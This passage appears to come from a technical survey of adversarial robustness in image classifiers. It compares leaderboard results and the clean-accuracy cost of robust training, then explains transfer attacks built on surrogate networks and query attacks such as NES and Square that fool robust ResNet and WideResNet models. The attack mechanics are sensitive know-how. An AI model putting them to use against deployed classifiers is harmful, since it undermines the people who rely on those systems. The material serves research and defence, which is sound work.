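Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compiled the ImageNet standings as of July 2026, though the newest entry on any of the lists used dates from 2024. Swin-L with MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255, 62.12%, with a clean accuracy of 78.80%. Nobody appears to have adapted an attack to this version, so its true robustness may be a few points lower, as it was on CIFAR-10. WRN-50-2 is 24 points behind at 38.14%, which is now also below the 46.69% average for the 30 ImageNet entries. AutoAttack overturns about 21% of the leader's correct answers and 44% of WRN-50-2's.

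Size explains little of this gap, as the figures that Djilani and colleagues give for their targets show:

| Network | Weights (millions) | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 196.5 | 59.56% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 197.8 | 58.48% |
| Swin-B | 87.8 | 56.16% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 88.6 | 55.82% |
| ViT-S with ConvStem | 22.8 | 48.08% |
| WRN-50-2 | 68.9 | 38.14% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 34.96% |
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 25.32% |

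Swin and ViT are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to relate distant parts of an image. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional design. The small ViT has a third as many weights as WRN-50-2 but is 10 points more robust.

The newer Swin and ConvNeXt networks also had much more elaborate training than WRN-50-2, including large-scale pretraining, heavy data augmentation and weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training. Because architecture and training changed together, the ImageNet list can't show how much each contributed. The CIFAR-10 list is better for this because it has many networks of the same design.

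### Width, data and recipe on CIFAR-10

RobustBench listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 models in April 2026. For comparison, it also includes a standard WRN-28-10, which classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The WRN-34-10 of Mądry and colleagues scores 87.14% on clean images and 44.04% under AutoAttack, less than two points below the 45.8% they had measured with their own strongest attack. The top-ranked model is a WRN-94-16, with a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

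The leader is wider than Mądry and colleagues' network, but width accounts for only a small part of the 30-point improvement. In their own experiment on capacity, a tenfold increase in width raised the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained network from 79.4% to 87.3%, but its accuracy under PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%. Several later papers trained two networks that differ mainly in one respect, and their leaderboard entries allow similar comparisons:

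| What changed | Held the same | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 | Paper, no extra data | 57.30% to 58.09% |
| WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 | Paper, no extra data | 56.94% to 57.71% |
| WRN-34-10 to WRN-34-20 | Paper, no extra data | 52.86% to 53.57% |
| WRN-34-10 to WRN-70-16 | Paper, no extra data | 56.26% to 57.61% |
| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | Paper, 1 million synthetic images | 60.73% to 64.20% |
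| WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 | Paper, 100 million synthetic images | 63.38% to 66.10% |
| Extra photographs added | Paper, WRN-70-16 | 57.14% to 65.87% |
| Recipe, 2018 to 2022 | WRN-34-10, no extra data | 44.04% to 58.04% |

Doubling the width from 10 to 20 roughly quadruples the number of weights, but in the three papers that tried it, robust accuracy rose by only 0.7 to 0.8 points. Better training recipes raised it by 14 points with no change in width. Most of these recipes still use PGD training, with changes such as a different loss, weight averaging, or stopping before the network overfits.

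Training with extra photographs raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 by almost 9 points. Synthetic images also help, and RobustBench doesn't count them as extra data because they come from a generative model trained on the CIFAR-10 training set. With 100 million of them, even an 18-layer residual network reached 58.50%, more than any WideResNet on the RobustBench list trained without synthetic images or extra photographs. The quality of the synthetic images matters as well as their number. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports 67.31% for a WRN-28-10 trained with 20 million images from a newer generator, compared with 63.38% for an earlier WRN-28-10 trained with 100 million.

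Larger networks seem to benefit more when there is more training data. Without extra data, moving from WRN-34-10 to WRN-70-16, which has five to six times as many weights, gained 1.35 points. With synthetic images, moving from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, which has about seven times as many weights, gained 2.7 to 3.5 points. The two largest networks from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) fit this pattern. Both were trained with 300 million synthetic images, and the WRN-94-16, which is twice as wide and slightly deeper, beat the WRN-82-8 by 2.1 points.

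*Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (2020) offers a reason why width alone improves robustness so little. Robust accuracy depends both on classifying the clean image correctly and on keeping the same answer when the image is perturbed. With the same training settings, wider networks classified clean images more accurately but were less stable under perturbation. The paper recommends giving the robustness term in the loss more weight as the network gets wider. Its WRN-34-15 reached 60.65% robust accuracy with extra data, only slightly more than the 60.04% of a narrower WRN-28-10 from another 2020 paper.

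How a network's channels are distributed across its layers also matters. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that reducing the capacity of the last group of blocks can improve robustness. A WRN-34 redesigned this way scored 61.56% with extra data, and 62.54% with weight averaging.

Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws that relate robust accuracy to model size, data quantity and data quality. They found that earlier leading networks had used computation inefficiently. Their WRN-82-8 has less than a third as many weights as the previous leader, WRN-70-16, but scored higher, at 71.59% against 70.69%. The scaling laws also predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, partly because some perturbations at 8/255 change the tiny images so much that people no longer see the original class.

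None of these comparisons uses ImageNet, but they suggest that the WRN-50-2 of Salman and colleagues ranks low more because of its plain training recipe than because of a lack of width.

### Outside the training budget

Networks trained at 4/255 have much lower robust accuracy at 8/255. The ConvNeXt-L in the ImageNet table has 58.48% robust accuracy at 4/255, but Liu and colleagues' attack reduced it to 30.56% at 8/255. They also tested a RaWideResNet-101-2, a redesigned wide residual network from the same leaderboard, whose accuracy fell from 73.44% on clean images to 23.71% at 8/255. If WRN-50-2 lost the same proportion of its accuracy between 4/255 and 8/255 as ConvNeXt-L did, it would have about 20% at 8/255.

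The decline continues at larger budgets. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 with adversarial training at 8/255, Liu and colleagues report these SDM success rates:

| Attack budget | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 33.21% | 58.79% | 80.16% | 92.63% | 99.46% |

At twice the training budget, the networks classify fewer than one image in ten correctly under white-box attack, and at three times the budget almost none. For WRN-50-2, 16/255 is four times the training budget, so a white-box attack would probably succeed on nearly every image. MI-FGSM transfer attacks succeeded on only about 10% of images at 16/255. Adversarial examples almost certainly existed for most of the others, so the low success rate is evidence that the attacker knew little about the network.

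Changing the norm can be even more damaging. Scionis and colleagues tested one of Salman and colleagues' ℓ∞-trained ImageNet networks on 1,000 images. AutoAttack left it with 39.1% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, but only 2.2% at an ℓ2 budget of 3. The ℓ2 perturbations were at most half as long as one that changes every value by the full ℓ∞ budget, but they can concentrate on the values that matter. An ℓ2 budget of 3 changes each value in a 224 × 224 image by about 2 levels if spread evenly, but it can change 1,000 values by about 24 levels each.

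The same network kept only 3.0% at an ℓ1 budget of 40, which limits the summed size of all the changes. The ℓ∞ budget allows a total change of up to 2,361, so less than 2% of that total was enough to defeat the network when the attacker could choose where to make the changes.

Some newer networks do better, even though they were also trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations. A network from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) kept 51.3% under ℓ∞, 34.3% under ℓ2 and 40.9% under ℓ1 in the same AutoAttack tests. Robustness can therefore carry over to other norms, but a good ℓ∞ score doesn't guarantee that it will.

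Patches and rotations are also outside the ℓ∞ budget, and the min-max formula includes neither. A printed patch covers only part of an image but can change pixels there from black to white. A rotation of a few degrees moves every edge, and where a dark object meets a bright background, a shift of one pixel can change a value by more than 100 levels.

Scionis and colleagues' closest test to a patch attack uses the ℓ0 norm, which counts how many places in the image change, regardless of how much. They measured each network's robust accuracy over the whole range of budgets, as a percentage of what the best network for each image achieved. The network from Salman and colleagues scored 61.9% under ℓ∞ and 12.8% under ℓ0. The ℓ0 result gives little reason to expect protection against a patch, although scattered changes aren't the same as a patch.

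Common corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, occur without an attacker. Adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in the benchmark, but fog is an unfavourable case. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest fog setting, a standard WRN-28-10 classified 74.4% correctly, compared with 31.1% for an adversarially trained WRN-28-10 and 38.8% and 22.0% for two other robust networks.

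### The cost in clean accuracy

Robustness papers usually report the clean accuracy of the defended network without saying what the same network would score after ordinary training. Bunzel calculated the difference for 184 of RobustBench's 186 models. Where the exact architecture had no published standard accuracy, Bunzel used a related one:

| Dataset and budget | Average loss against a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
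|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 at 0.5 | 3.50 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 7.59 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | 17.47 points | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ at 4/255 | 8.52 points | 8.52 points |

CIFAR-100 images are the same size as those in CIFAR-10 but fall into 100 classes, and the loss of accuracy is much larger. One likely reason is that small changes more easily disturb finer distinctions between classes. On ImageNet, the average loss is nearly the same as the 8.6 points that WRN-50-2 lost in Salman and colleagues' comparison. That comparison is cleaner than most of Bunzel's because Salman and colleagues trained both networks themselves, while Bunzel took the standard accuracies from published sources with varying recipes.

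A developer who doesn't need adversarial robustness could also choose a better architecture. The best standard ImageNet model in Bunzel's data scores 91.00%, almost 18 points above the average robust model and more than 22 points above WRN-50-2. The gap has narrowed. Robust ImageNet models from 2020 averaged 60.25% on clean images, and those from 2024 averaged 77.35%.

On CIFAR-10, the leading WRN-94-16 has a clean accuracy only 1.1 points below that of the standard WRN-28-10 on RobustBench. This gap understates the accuracy lost to robust training, because the robust network is much larger and was trained on 300 million synthetic images. The best standard CIFAR-10 model scores 99.50%, 5.8 points higher than the WRN-94-16.

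## Transfer experiments: attacks prepared on another model

AutoAttack finds an adversarial example within 4/255 for more than 40% of the images that the robust WRN-50-2 classifies correctly. When Djilani and colleagues ran ten transfer attacks on the same network from a standard surrogate, the best one succeeded on only 2.78%. Knowing why adversarial examples transfer helps in judging how much of this failure is due to the target's robustness and how much to the choice of surrogate.

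### Why adversarial examples transfer

Adversarial examples can transfer between two models even when the directions that fool them differ for many of the inputs. For the linear score with equal weights of size m, the white-box shift at 4/255 was about 2,361m. Suppose a transfer attacker copies the directions from a surrogate, and these are right for 55% of the inputs and wrong for 45%. The wrong moves cancel most of the right ones, leaving a net 10%, which shifts the score by about 236m. This is a tenth of the white-box shift but roughly 40 times the typical shift from random noise of the same size.

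For a deep network, a similar calculation holds approximately for small changes. If g is the gradient of the target's loss at the original image, a perturbation δ changes that loss by about

$$g\cdot\delta=\|g\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\cos\varphi,$$

where φ is the angle between the gradient and the perturbation. The budget limits the length of δ, and the surrogate determines its direction. Adversarial training can weaken a transfer attack in two ways. It smooths the target's loss, which makes g smaller, and it can turn g away from the directions that a standard surrogate supplies.

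Several theories try to explain why the gradients of separately trained models align. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) summarises earlier work that attributes failed transfer to mismatches in the models' internal geometry, such as a low correlation between their learned features. One influential theory concerns "non-robust features", patterns that help to predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. Two standard models trained on the same photographs are likely to learn many of the same faint patterns, so an attack that reverses them in one model will often fool the other. Adversarial training discourages a model from relying on these patterns, because the attacker can reverse them within the budget. If the theory is right, attacks from standard surrogates should mostly fail on robust targets.

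Djilani and colleagues reviewed the evidence for ten theories of transfer. Researchers had tested five only on undefended targets, and another three only on undefended or FGSM-trained targets. The theories may still hold for robust models, but most of the original experiments couldn't show that they do.

Similar architecture is a less reliable explanation. Zheng and colleagues tested all 144 surrogate–target pairs among twelve standard ImageNet models from four families. Attacks transferred noticeably within every family but unevenly across families. They transferred well between ConvNeXt and Swin models, even though ConvNeXt uses convolutions and Swin uses attention.

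Zheng and colleagues proposed a different measure, Adversarial Divergence, which compares the distributions of perturbations that fool each model. Pairs with a lower divergence had higher transfer rates. This finding is nearly circular, since models with similar adversarial examples would be expected to share them. The measure may still help an attacker choose a surrogate.

### Methods for improving transfer

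Plain PGD tends to overfit the surrogate, so most transfer attacks keep its basic loop but change either the gradient or the model used to compute it.

MI-FGSM adds momentum, a running total of past gradients. With θ_s for the surrogate's weights, its update is

$$g_t=\mu\,g_{t-1}+\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta_s,x_t,y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta_s,x_t,y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}(g_t)\big).$$

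Dividing by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values, puts the gradients from all steps on the same scale. The decay factor μ controls how quickly old gradients fade. Djilani and colleagues set it to 1, so the gradients don't fade. If the first three scaled gradients for one pixel value are 3, 2 and −1, in arbitrary units, PGD would lower the value at the third step, but MI-FGSM raises it again because the running total is still 4. A direction that persists over several steps is less likely to be a peculiarity of the surrogate at one point.

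DI-FGSM adds input diversity by resizing the image slightly and padding the edges before computing the gradient. In RobustBlack, it does this with a probability of one half at each step. The perturbation then has to work on several versions of the image, so it can't depend on the exact position of every pixel.

TI-FGSM smooths the gradient with a 15 × 15 Gaussian kernel, replacing each value with a weighted average of its neighbours. This produces broad patches of change instead of fine-grained noise, so the perturbation should still work if the target model responds to slightly shifted parts of the image. The RobustBlack version also uses random resizing.

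Ghost networks are random variants of one surrogate. At every step, the attack multiplies the surrogate's shortcut connections by random factors between 0.78 and 1.22 and computes the gradient on the altered network. This gives the attacker some of the variety of several surrogates without training additional models.

LGV ("large geometric vicinity") gets its variety from copies of the weights saved during further training. The revised RobustBlack paper uses 40 copies saved over five epochs. The idea is that weights from a broad region of low loss make better surrogates than one fully converged network.

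RobustBlack includes three more transfer attacks besides Admix and a universal attack, which uses one perturbation for all images. VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM adjust each gradient using five nearby points, and VNI-FGSM also computes the gradient at a point one step ahead. The skip gradient method halves the gradient through each residual block but leaves the shortcut's gradient unchanged.

### Standard surrogates against the robust WRN-50-2

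The table compares success rates against a standard ResNet-50 with those against the robust WRN-50-2. The surrogate is a standard WRN-50-2 in the first column of figures and a standard ResNet-50 in the others:

| Attack | Standard ResNet-50, 4/255 | Robust WRN-50-2, 4/255 | Robust WRN-50-2, 8/255 | Robust WRN-50-2, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.77% | 1.34% | 3.82% | 10.02% |
| DI-FGSM | 71.31% | 1.99% | 4.60% | 12.09% |
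| TI-FGSM | 43.59% | 2.78% | 6.06% | 17.27% |
| VMI-FGSM | 66.79% | 1.48% | 4.52% | 12.50% |
| VNI-FGSM | 68.00% | 1.59% | 4.66% | 13.02% |
| Admix | 77.90% | 2.12% | 5.13% | 12.94% |
| Ghost networks | 64.53% | 1.49% | 3.67% | 10.52% |
| LGV | 90.11% | 2.58% | 5.39% | 13.92% |
| Skip gradient | not tested | 1.43% | 3.79% | 9.96% |
| Universal | 8.89% | 0.93% | 2.62% | 7.95% |

The change of surrogate can't explain the drop at 4/255. When Djilani and colleagues used the standard WRN-50-2 to attack a robust ResNet-50, the success rates were just as low, between 0.98% and 2.54%. They attacked a standard ResNet-50 from the same surrogate, so the two targets differed only in their training.

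For the robust WRN-50-2, MI-FGSM's 1.34% success rate is about 46 of the 3,423 images the network first classified correctly. The universal attack succeeded on about 32. Many of MI-FGSM's successes may therefore be images so close to a decision boundary that very different perturbations change the label. The same network misclassified 42.87% of images under AutoAttack, so the best transfer attack succeeded on only about one in fifteen of the vulnerable images.

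When the perturbation budget grows fourfold, from 4/255 to 16/255, the success rate grows about sixfold for TI-FGSM and more than sevenfold for MI-FGSM. Using five times as many steps at 16/255 raised TI-FGSM's success rate only from 17.27% to 19.11% and slightly lowered Admix's, from 12.94% to 12.50%, so the attacks weren't failing because they had too few steps. Against the standard ResNet-50 at 16/255, every attack in the table that Djilani and colleagues tested, except the universal one, succeeded on more than 83% of images.

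TI-FGSM is the best attack on the robust WRN-50-2 at all three budgets, although it was one of the worst against the standard ResNet-50 at 4/255. Measurements by Zheng and colleagues of which spatial frequencies influence a model's predictions suggest why. Low frequencies are broad changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. The standard models largely ignored very low frequencies, while the adversarially trained ones relied most on the frequencies that the standard models ignored. A perturbation mostly follows the surrogate's gradient, so it contains the frequencies that influence the surrogate. Smoothing the gradient moves the perturbation towards lower frequencies, where a robust target is probably more sensitive.

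### Robust surrogates

An attacker doesn't have to use a standard surrogate, since anyone can download robust networks. Djilani and colleagues therefore repeated the transfer attacks from a standard WRN-101-2 and from a robust variant of it, still at 4/255. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the standard surrogate and the second for the robust one:

| Target | MI-FGSM | Ghost networks | LGV |
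|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 51.62% → 15.96% | 49.36% → 17.95% | 87.39% → 81.34% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 0.98% → 12.44% | 1.13% → 14.15% | 2.17% → 2.78% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.60% → 9.67% | 0.48% → 9.23% | 1.05% → 1.60% |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.51% → 8.94% | 0.53% → 8.16% | 1.10% → 1.57% |

With the robust surrogate, MI-FGSM succeeded about 13 times as often on ResNet-18 and 18 times as often on Swin-L as with a standard one. The ghost-network attack's success on Swin-L rose about fifteenfold. Much of the resistance in the earlier results was therefore specific to attacks from standard surrogates. However, the same robust surrogate cut MI-FGSM's success on the standard ResNet-50 by more than two-thirds. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is robust has to guess which kind of surrogate to use, or try both.

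WRN-50-2 was not a target in this experiment, but its robustness under AutoAttack is between that of ResNet-18 and Swin-L, on which MI-FGSM succeeded 12.44% and 8.94% of the time. A reasonable guess for WRN-50-2 is therefore around 10%, though the rate could be higher because the robust surrogate is also a wide residual network. Even the improved rates are far below those of white-box attacks such as AutoAttack, which succeeded on 50.53% of images for ResNet-18 and 25.98% for Swin-L.

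Djilani and colleagues tested whether gradient similarity could explain these results. For 1,000 ImageNet images, they computed the gradient of each model's loss with respect to the image and measured the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's and target's gradients. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The gradients of robust targets aligned better with those of robust surrogates than with those of standard ones, even when the architectures and sizes were very different. By the formula for the change in loss, better alignment should mean stronger transfer.

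One of the defended models in RobustBlack gives some further support. It combines a robust network with a standard one, so it should share weaknesses with both kinds of surrogate. MI-FGSM attacks prepared on the standard surrogate succeeded against it on 2.00% of images, about four times the rate for Swin-L. Those prepared on the robust surrogate succeeded on 7.59%, a lower rate than for Swin-L.

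The results also fit the frequency explanation for TI-FGSM. If smoothing helps because a standard surrogate's gradients have too little low-frequency content, it should stop helping once the surrogate is robust. With the robust surrogate, TI-FGSM did no better than MI-FGSM on ResNet-18 (12.39% against 12.44%) and did worse on Swin-L (6.78% against 8.94%).

LGV gained almost nothing from the robust surrogate because its extra training destroys the surrogate's robustness. Djilani and colleagues checked ten of the weight copies that LGV collected from the robust WRN-101-2. All ten had a robust accuracy of 0%, whereas ten ghost networks made from the same surrogate averaged 51.54%. LGV's surrogates had therefore become standard models, which would explain both its low success on robust targets and its 81.34% success on the standard ResNet-50. An LGV variant that used adversarial training for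 the extra epochs might avoid the problem, but RobustBlack doesn't include one.

### The same pattern on CIFAR-10 in 2017

Mądry and colleagues had already found that a robust surrogate is much more dangerous to a robust target. They attacked their wide PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network with PGD examples from several sources at 8/255. The success rates below are converted from its accuracy and are approximate for the transferred examples:

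| Source of the examples | Target's accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 87.3% | – |
| Wide network with standard training | 86.0% | 1.5% |
| Narrow network with PGD training | 72.1% | 17.4% |
| Independently trained copy of the target | 64.2% | 26.5% |
| The target itself, 7 steps | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| The target itself, 20 steps | 45.8% | 47.5% |

The standard copy has the same architecture as the target and was trained on the same photographs, but its examples fooled the target about 1.5% of the time. Examples from the independently trained robust copy fooled the target 26.5% of the time, more than half the strongest white-box attack's rate. Mądry and colleagues used copies because they expected networks with the same architecture and training method to be the worst case for the defender.

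Attacks also transferred less effectively from the wide robust network to the wide standard one. Examples from a separately trained standard copy reduced the standard network's accuracy to 0.0%, while examples from the robust network left it at 79.7%. The 2017 results therefore show the same pattern as those in RobustBlack, but on smaller images and with twice the perturbation budget.

A strong white-box attack doesn't necessarily transfer well. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD with the Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss. As a white-box attack, it was nearly as strong as ordinary PGD, leaving the target with 46.8% accuracy. But when they transferred examples from the independently trained copy, the target's accuracy was 78.7% against CW and 64.2% against ordinary PGD.

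They also concluded that larger networks resist transfer better. Accuracy under attacks transferred between two PGD-trained networks was 57.7% when both were narrow and 64.2% when both were wide. But the narrow network classified only 79.4% of clean images correctly. The attacks overturned about 27.3% of its correct answers and 26.5% of the wide network's, so most of the apparent benefit of width came from higher clean accuracy.

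The closest match to an independently trained copy of WRN-50-2 would be another robust network from Salman and colleagues, such as their ResNet-50, which had the same training recipe and budget. Nobody in these studies used that ResNet-50 to attack WRN-50-2. If a developer deploys the published WRN-50-2 without retraining it, an attacker who guesses this can download the same weights and run a white-box attack.

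### BlackboxBench

BlackboxBench covers far more transfer attacks than RobustBlack but has fewer robust targets. Zheng and colleagues implemented 30 attacks and ran 13,332 transfer evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For ImageNet, they used 1,000 images from a 2017 adversarial competition, five surrogates and 17 targets. Only three of the targets were adversarially trained, including the robust ResNet-50 from Salman and colleagues. The untargeted attacks could change each pixel value by up to 0.03, just under 8/255.

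The best single untargeted attack was SIA, which applies many different transformations to each image. Combining it with an ensemble of surrogates raised the success rate to 78.5%, averaged over all targets. This average shows little about robust models, because an attack that always fooled the 14 standard targets and never fooled the three robust ones would still score 82.4%. Djilani and colleagues didn't test SIA, so its success rate against WRN-50-2 is unknown.

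In a separate experiment, Zheng and colleagues compared standard and robust versions of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B. Attacks generally transferred very poorly between standard and robust models. With DI-FGSM, the best surrogate for the robust ResNet-50 was the robust ConvNeXt-B rather than the standard ResNet-50, so sharing the same kind of training mattered more than sharing the same architecture.

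The benchmark also found that momentum can weaken an attack. MI-FGSM worked best with 10 steps, probably because the accumulated gradients pushed it past good solutions in longer runs. A smaller step size corrected this. In RobustBlack, by contrast, MI-FGSM's success rate on the standard ResNet-50 at 16/255 rose from 88.79% to 93.79% with five times as many steps. The larger perturbation budget may explain the difference, as it gives the attack more room to improve.

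### Larger budgets and other surrogates

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, compared standard and robust surrogates more broadly, using standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures. For the adversarial versions, they used "free" adversarial training, which reduces computation by using each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

For the main experiment, they attacked sixteen larger models from eight smaller ones, with equal numbers of standard and robust models in each group. They used 2,000 ImageNet images and a budget of 16/255. Their attack, MIG, combines momentum with integrated gradients, which add up a model's gradients over a series of images that brighten from black to the original. The table gives the targets' average accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

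| Surrogates | Robust targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Standard | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Robust surrogates were much more effective against robust targets, as in RobustBlack. They remained effective across architectures, and attacks transferred from one convolutional network to another left robust targets with 9.02% accuracy. Awad and colleagues argue that each robust model released may make others easier to attack.

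Their comparison between the two kinds of target is less convincing. They take the robust targets' lower accuracy as a sign that robust models are especially vulnerable to one another. But adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy too, and the table includes mistakes the models would have made without an attack. Comparing surrogates within a column avoids this problem because the targets are the same.

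Awad and colleagues found that robust surrogates also worked better against standard targets, while Djilani and colleagues found in RobustBlack that they worked much worse. The fourfold difference in budget may explain the conflict, as may the surrogates' degree of robustness. Djilani and colleagues used an extremely robust surrogate and note that mildly robust models may behave differently. The free adversarial training used by Awad and colleagues may have produced milder robustness. An experiment that varied the budget and the surrogate's robustness separately could settle the question.

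*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also reports high success rates at 16/255. With a robust Swin-B as the surrogate, plain PGD with no refinements to improve transfer succeeded on an average of 78.5% of images across four targets, ranging from 68.0% to 95.6%. If these targets are comparable to WRN-50-2, the 17.27% that TI-FGSM achieved at the same budget badly understates what an attacker could do with a better surrogate.

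The paper treats 16/255 as the usual budget for transfer attacks and calls 4/255 an overly strict test. But 4/255 is more relevant for judging the robust WRN-50-2, because it was trained with that budget.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and chose surrogates from across the ranking. It then used each surrogate to prepare nine attacks on the other defended models. The surrogate's robustness had no significant effect on transfer. Together with the earlier results, this suggests that using a defended surrogate matters more than how robust that surrogate is.

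Using several standard surrogates at once doesn't obviously solve the problem. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reports attacks prepared on four standard convolutional networks together. Against an adversarially trained model, a basic ensemble attack had a success rate of 43.4% and two other ensemble attacks had rates of 41.6% and 43.8%, all far above the rates in RobustBlack. The same three attacks ranged from 9.9% to 67.4% on a standard Swin. Since the choice of attack hardly changed the rate on the adversarially trained model, most of the successes there may be images that the model misclassified anyway.

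The choice of surrogate matters for other image classifiers too. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depended on what the two detectors had in common. A shared architecture mattered more for one attack, and shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. According to the paper, a low transfer rate may come from a poorly matched pair and does not necessarily mean that the target is robust.

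### Defending only against transfer

Adversarial training, which aims to make a model resist every perturbation within the budget, lowered WRN-50-2's clean accuracy by more than 8 points. *PubDef* (2023) proposes a narrower defence for developers who can accept almost no loss of clean accuracy. The defence focuses on transfer attacks from publicly available models, which the paper considers the most feasible of the attacks that other security measures can't prevent. Limiting queries, for example, doesn't stop an attack prepared on a downloaded model.

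Mądry and colleagues discussed an earlier defence that trained a network on adversarial examples from similar networks, and pointed out that PGD could still reliably fool such a network once the attacker had its weights. A defence with a narrower aim, like PubDef, therefore also has a narrower guarantee, which depends on keeping the weights secret and anticipating the surrogates that attackers will use.

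## Query experiments: attacks that learn from the target's answers

Unlike a transfer attack, a query attack uses the target's answer to each attempt to choose its next change to the image, so it doesn't depend on a surrogate having the right gradients. Djilani and colleagues ran one such attack, Square, on the robust WRN-50-2, with access to the network's scores and 1,000 queries per image. It succeeded on 15.09% of the images the network had classified correctly, more than five times the rate of the best transfer attack from a standard surrogate. The other query attacks they tried did little better than transfer attacks.

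### Estimating a gradient from scores

An attacker who knew the target's gradient could simply run PGD. Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimates that gradient from the target's scores. It moves the image a tiny distance in a random direction and queries the target, then moves it the same distance the opposite way and queries again. The difference between the two margins gives the slope in that direction. Dong and colleagues write the estimate from q random directions u₁ to u_q as

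$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{J(x+\sigma u_i,y)-J(x-\sigma u_i,y)}{2\sigma}\,u_i ,$$

where J is the margin and σ, the size of the tiny move, is 0.001. Each direction counts in proportion to its slope, so the directions that change the margin most have the most influence on the average. The attack then takes an ordinary PGD step to lower the margin, using the sign of ĝ in place of the true gradient's sign. With q = 100, one estimate takes 200 queries, and a limit of 20,000 queries allows 100 steps.

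The estimate is right on average but noisy, and the noise grows with the number of input values d. When the q directions come from a Gaussian distribution, as in NES, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly √(q/(q + d)). With 100 directions, the cosine is about 0.18 for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, and about 0.026 for an ImageNet input with 150,528 values. In the earlier example of a linear score with equal weights of size m, an ImageNet estimate would get about 51% of the signs right. A full-budget step would shift the score by about 49m, compared with 2,361m for a white-box attacker and 6m for random noise. Further estimates help, because their errors tend to cancel while the true slope adds up, but each one takes another 200 queries.

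Two related attacks sample differently. SPSA uses the same formula but makes every entry of u either +1 or −1. NAttack skips the gradient estimate and instead learns a Gaussian distribution around the image whose samples are likely to fool the target. Dong and colleagues ran all three on the wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues at 8/255, with up to 20,000 queries per image. For comparison, they also ran BIM, a white-box attack that is nearly the same as PGD. The success rates here are approximate conversions from accuracy:

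| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| NES | 65.5% | 25% |
| SPSA | 61.1% | 30% |
| NAttack | 48.6% | 44% |
| BIM (white-box) | 48.3% | 45% |

All three query attacks reduced a standard ResNet-56 to 0.0% accuracy. On the robust network, NES failed on many images where NAttack succeeded with the same number of queries, which means that much of the network's apparent resistance to NES came from the attack's weakness. NAttack nearly matched BIM on this network and did slightly better than BIM on a second robust network, trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions. However, some white-box attacks are stronger than BIM. AutoAttack leaves the network of Mądry and colleagues with 44.04% accuracy, so some vulnerable images had survived both NAttack and BIM.

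### Random search with squares

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. It tries a random change and keeps it only if the result improves.

The attack first adds vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, it raises or lowers each colour channel at random by the full budget, so at 4/255 a red value of 120 becomes either 116 or 124. If the target still gives the correct label, the attack chooses a square at a random position. For each colour channel, it moves the whole square to either the top or the bottom of the budget, so a red value of 116 may change to 124 or stay the same. The attack then queries the target and keeps the square if the margin has fallen, or returns to the previous image if it hasn't. It repeats this until the margin turns negative or it runs out of queries.

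The squares shrink as the attack proceeds. In the ImageNet tests of Andriushchenko and colleagues, the first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 × 50 pixels of a 224 × 224 input. In a run of 10,000 queries, the attack halves this area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 queries, so the last squares are about 3 pixels wide. Large squares can lower the margin quickly at first, and small ones make finer corrections later.

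Squares work well because a convolutional layer reads the image through small square filters. For a given number of changed pixels, a square fully covers more filter positions than any other shape. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on a standard ResNet-50 at a budget of 12.75/255, where Square needed 73 queries on average. The average rose to 339 when they scattered the changed pixels across the image, and to 153 when they kept the squares but drew a separate sign for every pixel. The stripes also help: on VGG-16, another standard network, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half the images.

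At 4/255, Square succeeded against the standard ResNet-50 on 99.7% of images within 10,000 queries. Half of the successes took at most 213 queries, but the average was 652 because some images took far longer.

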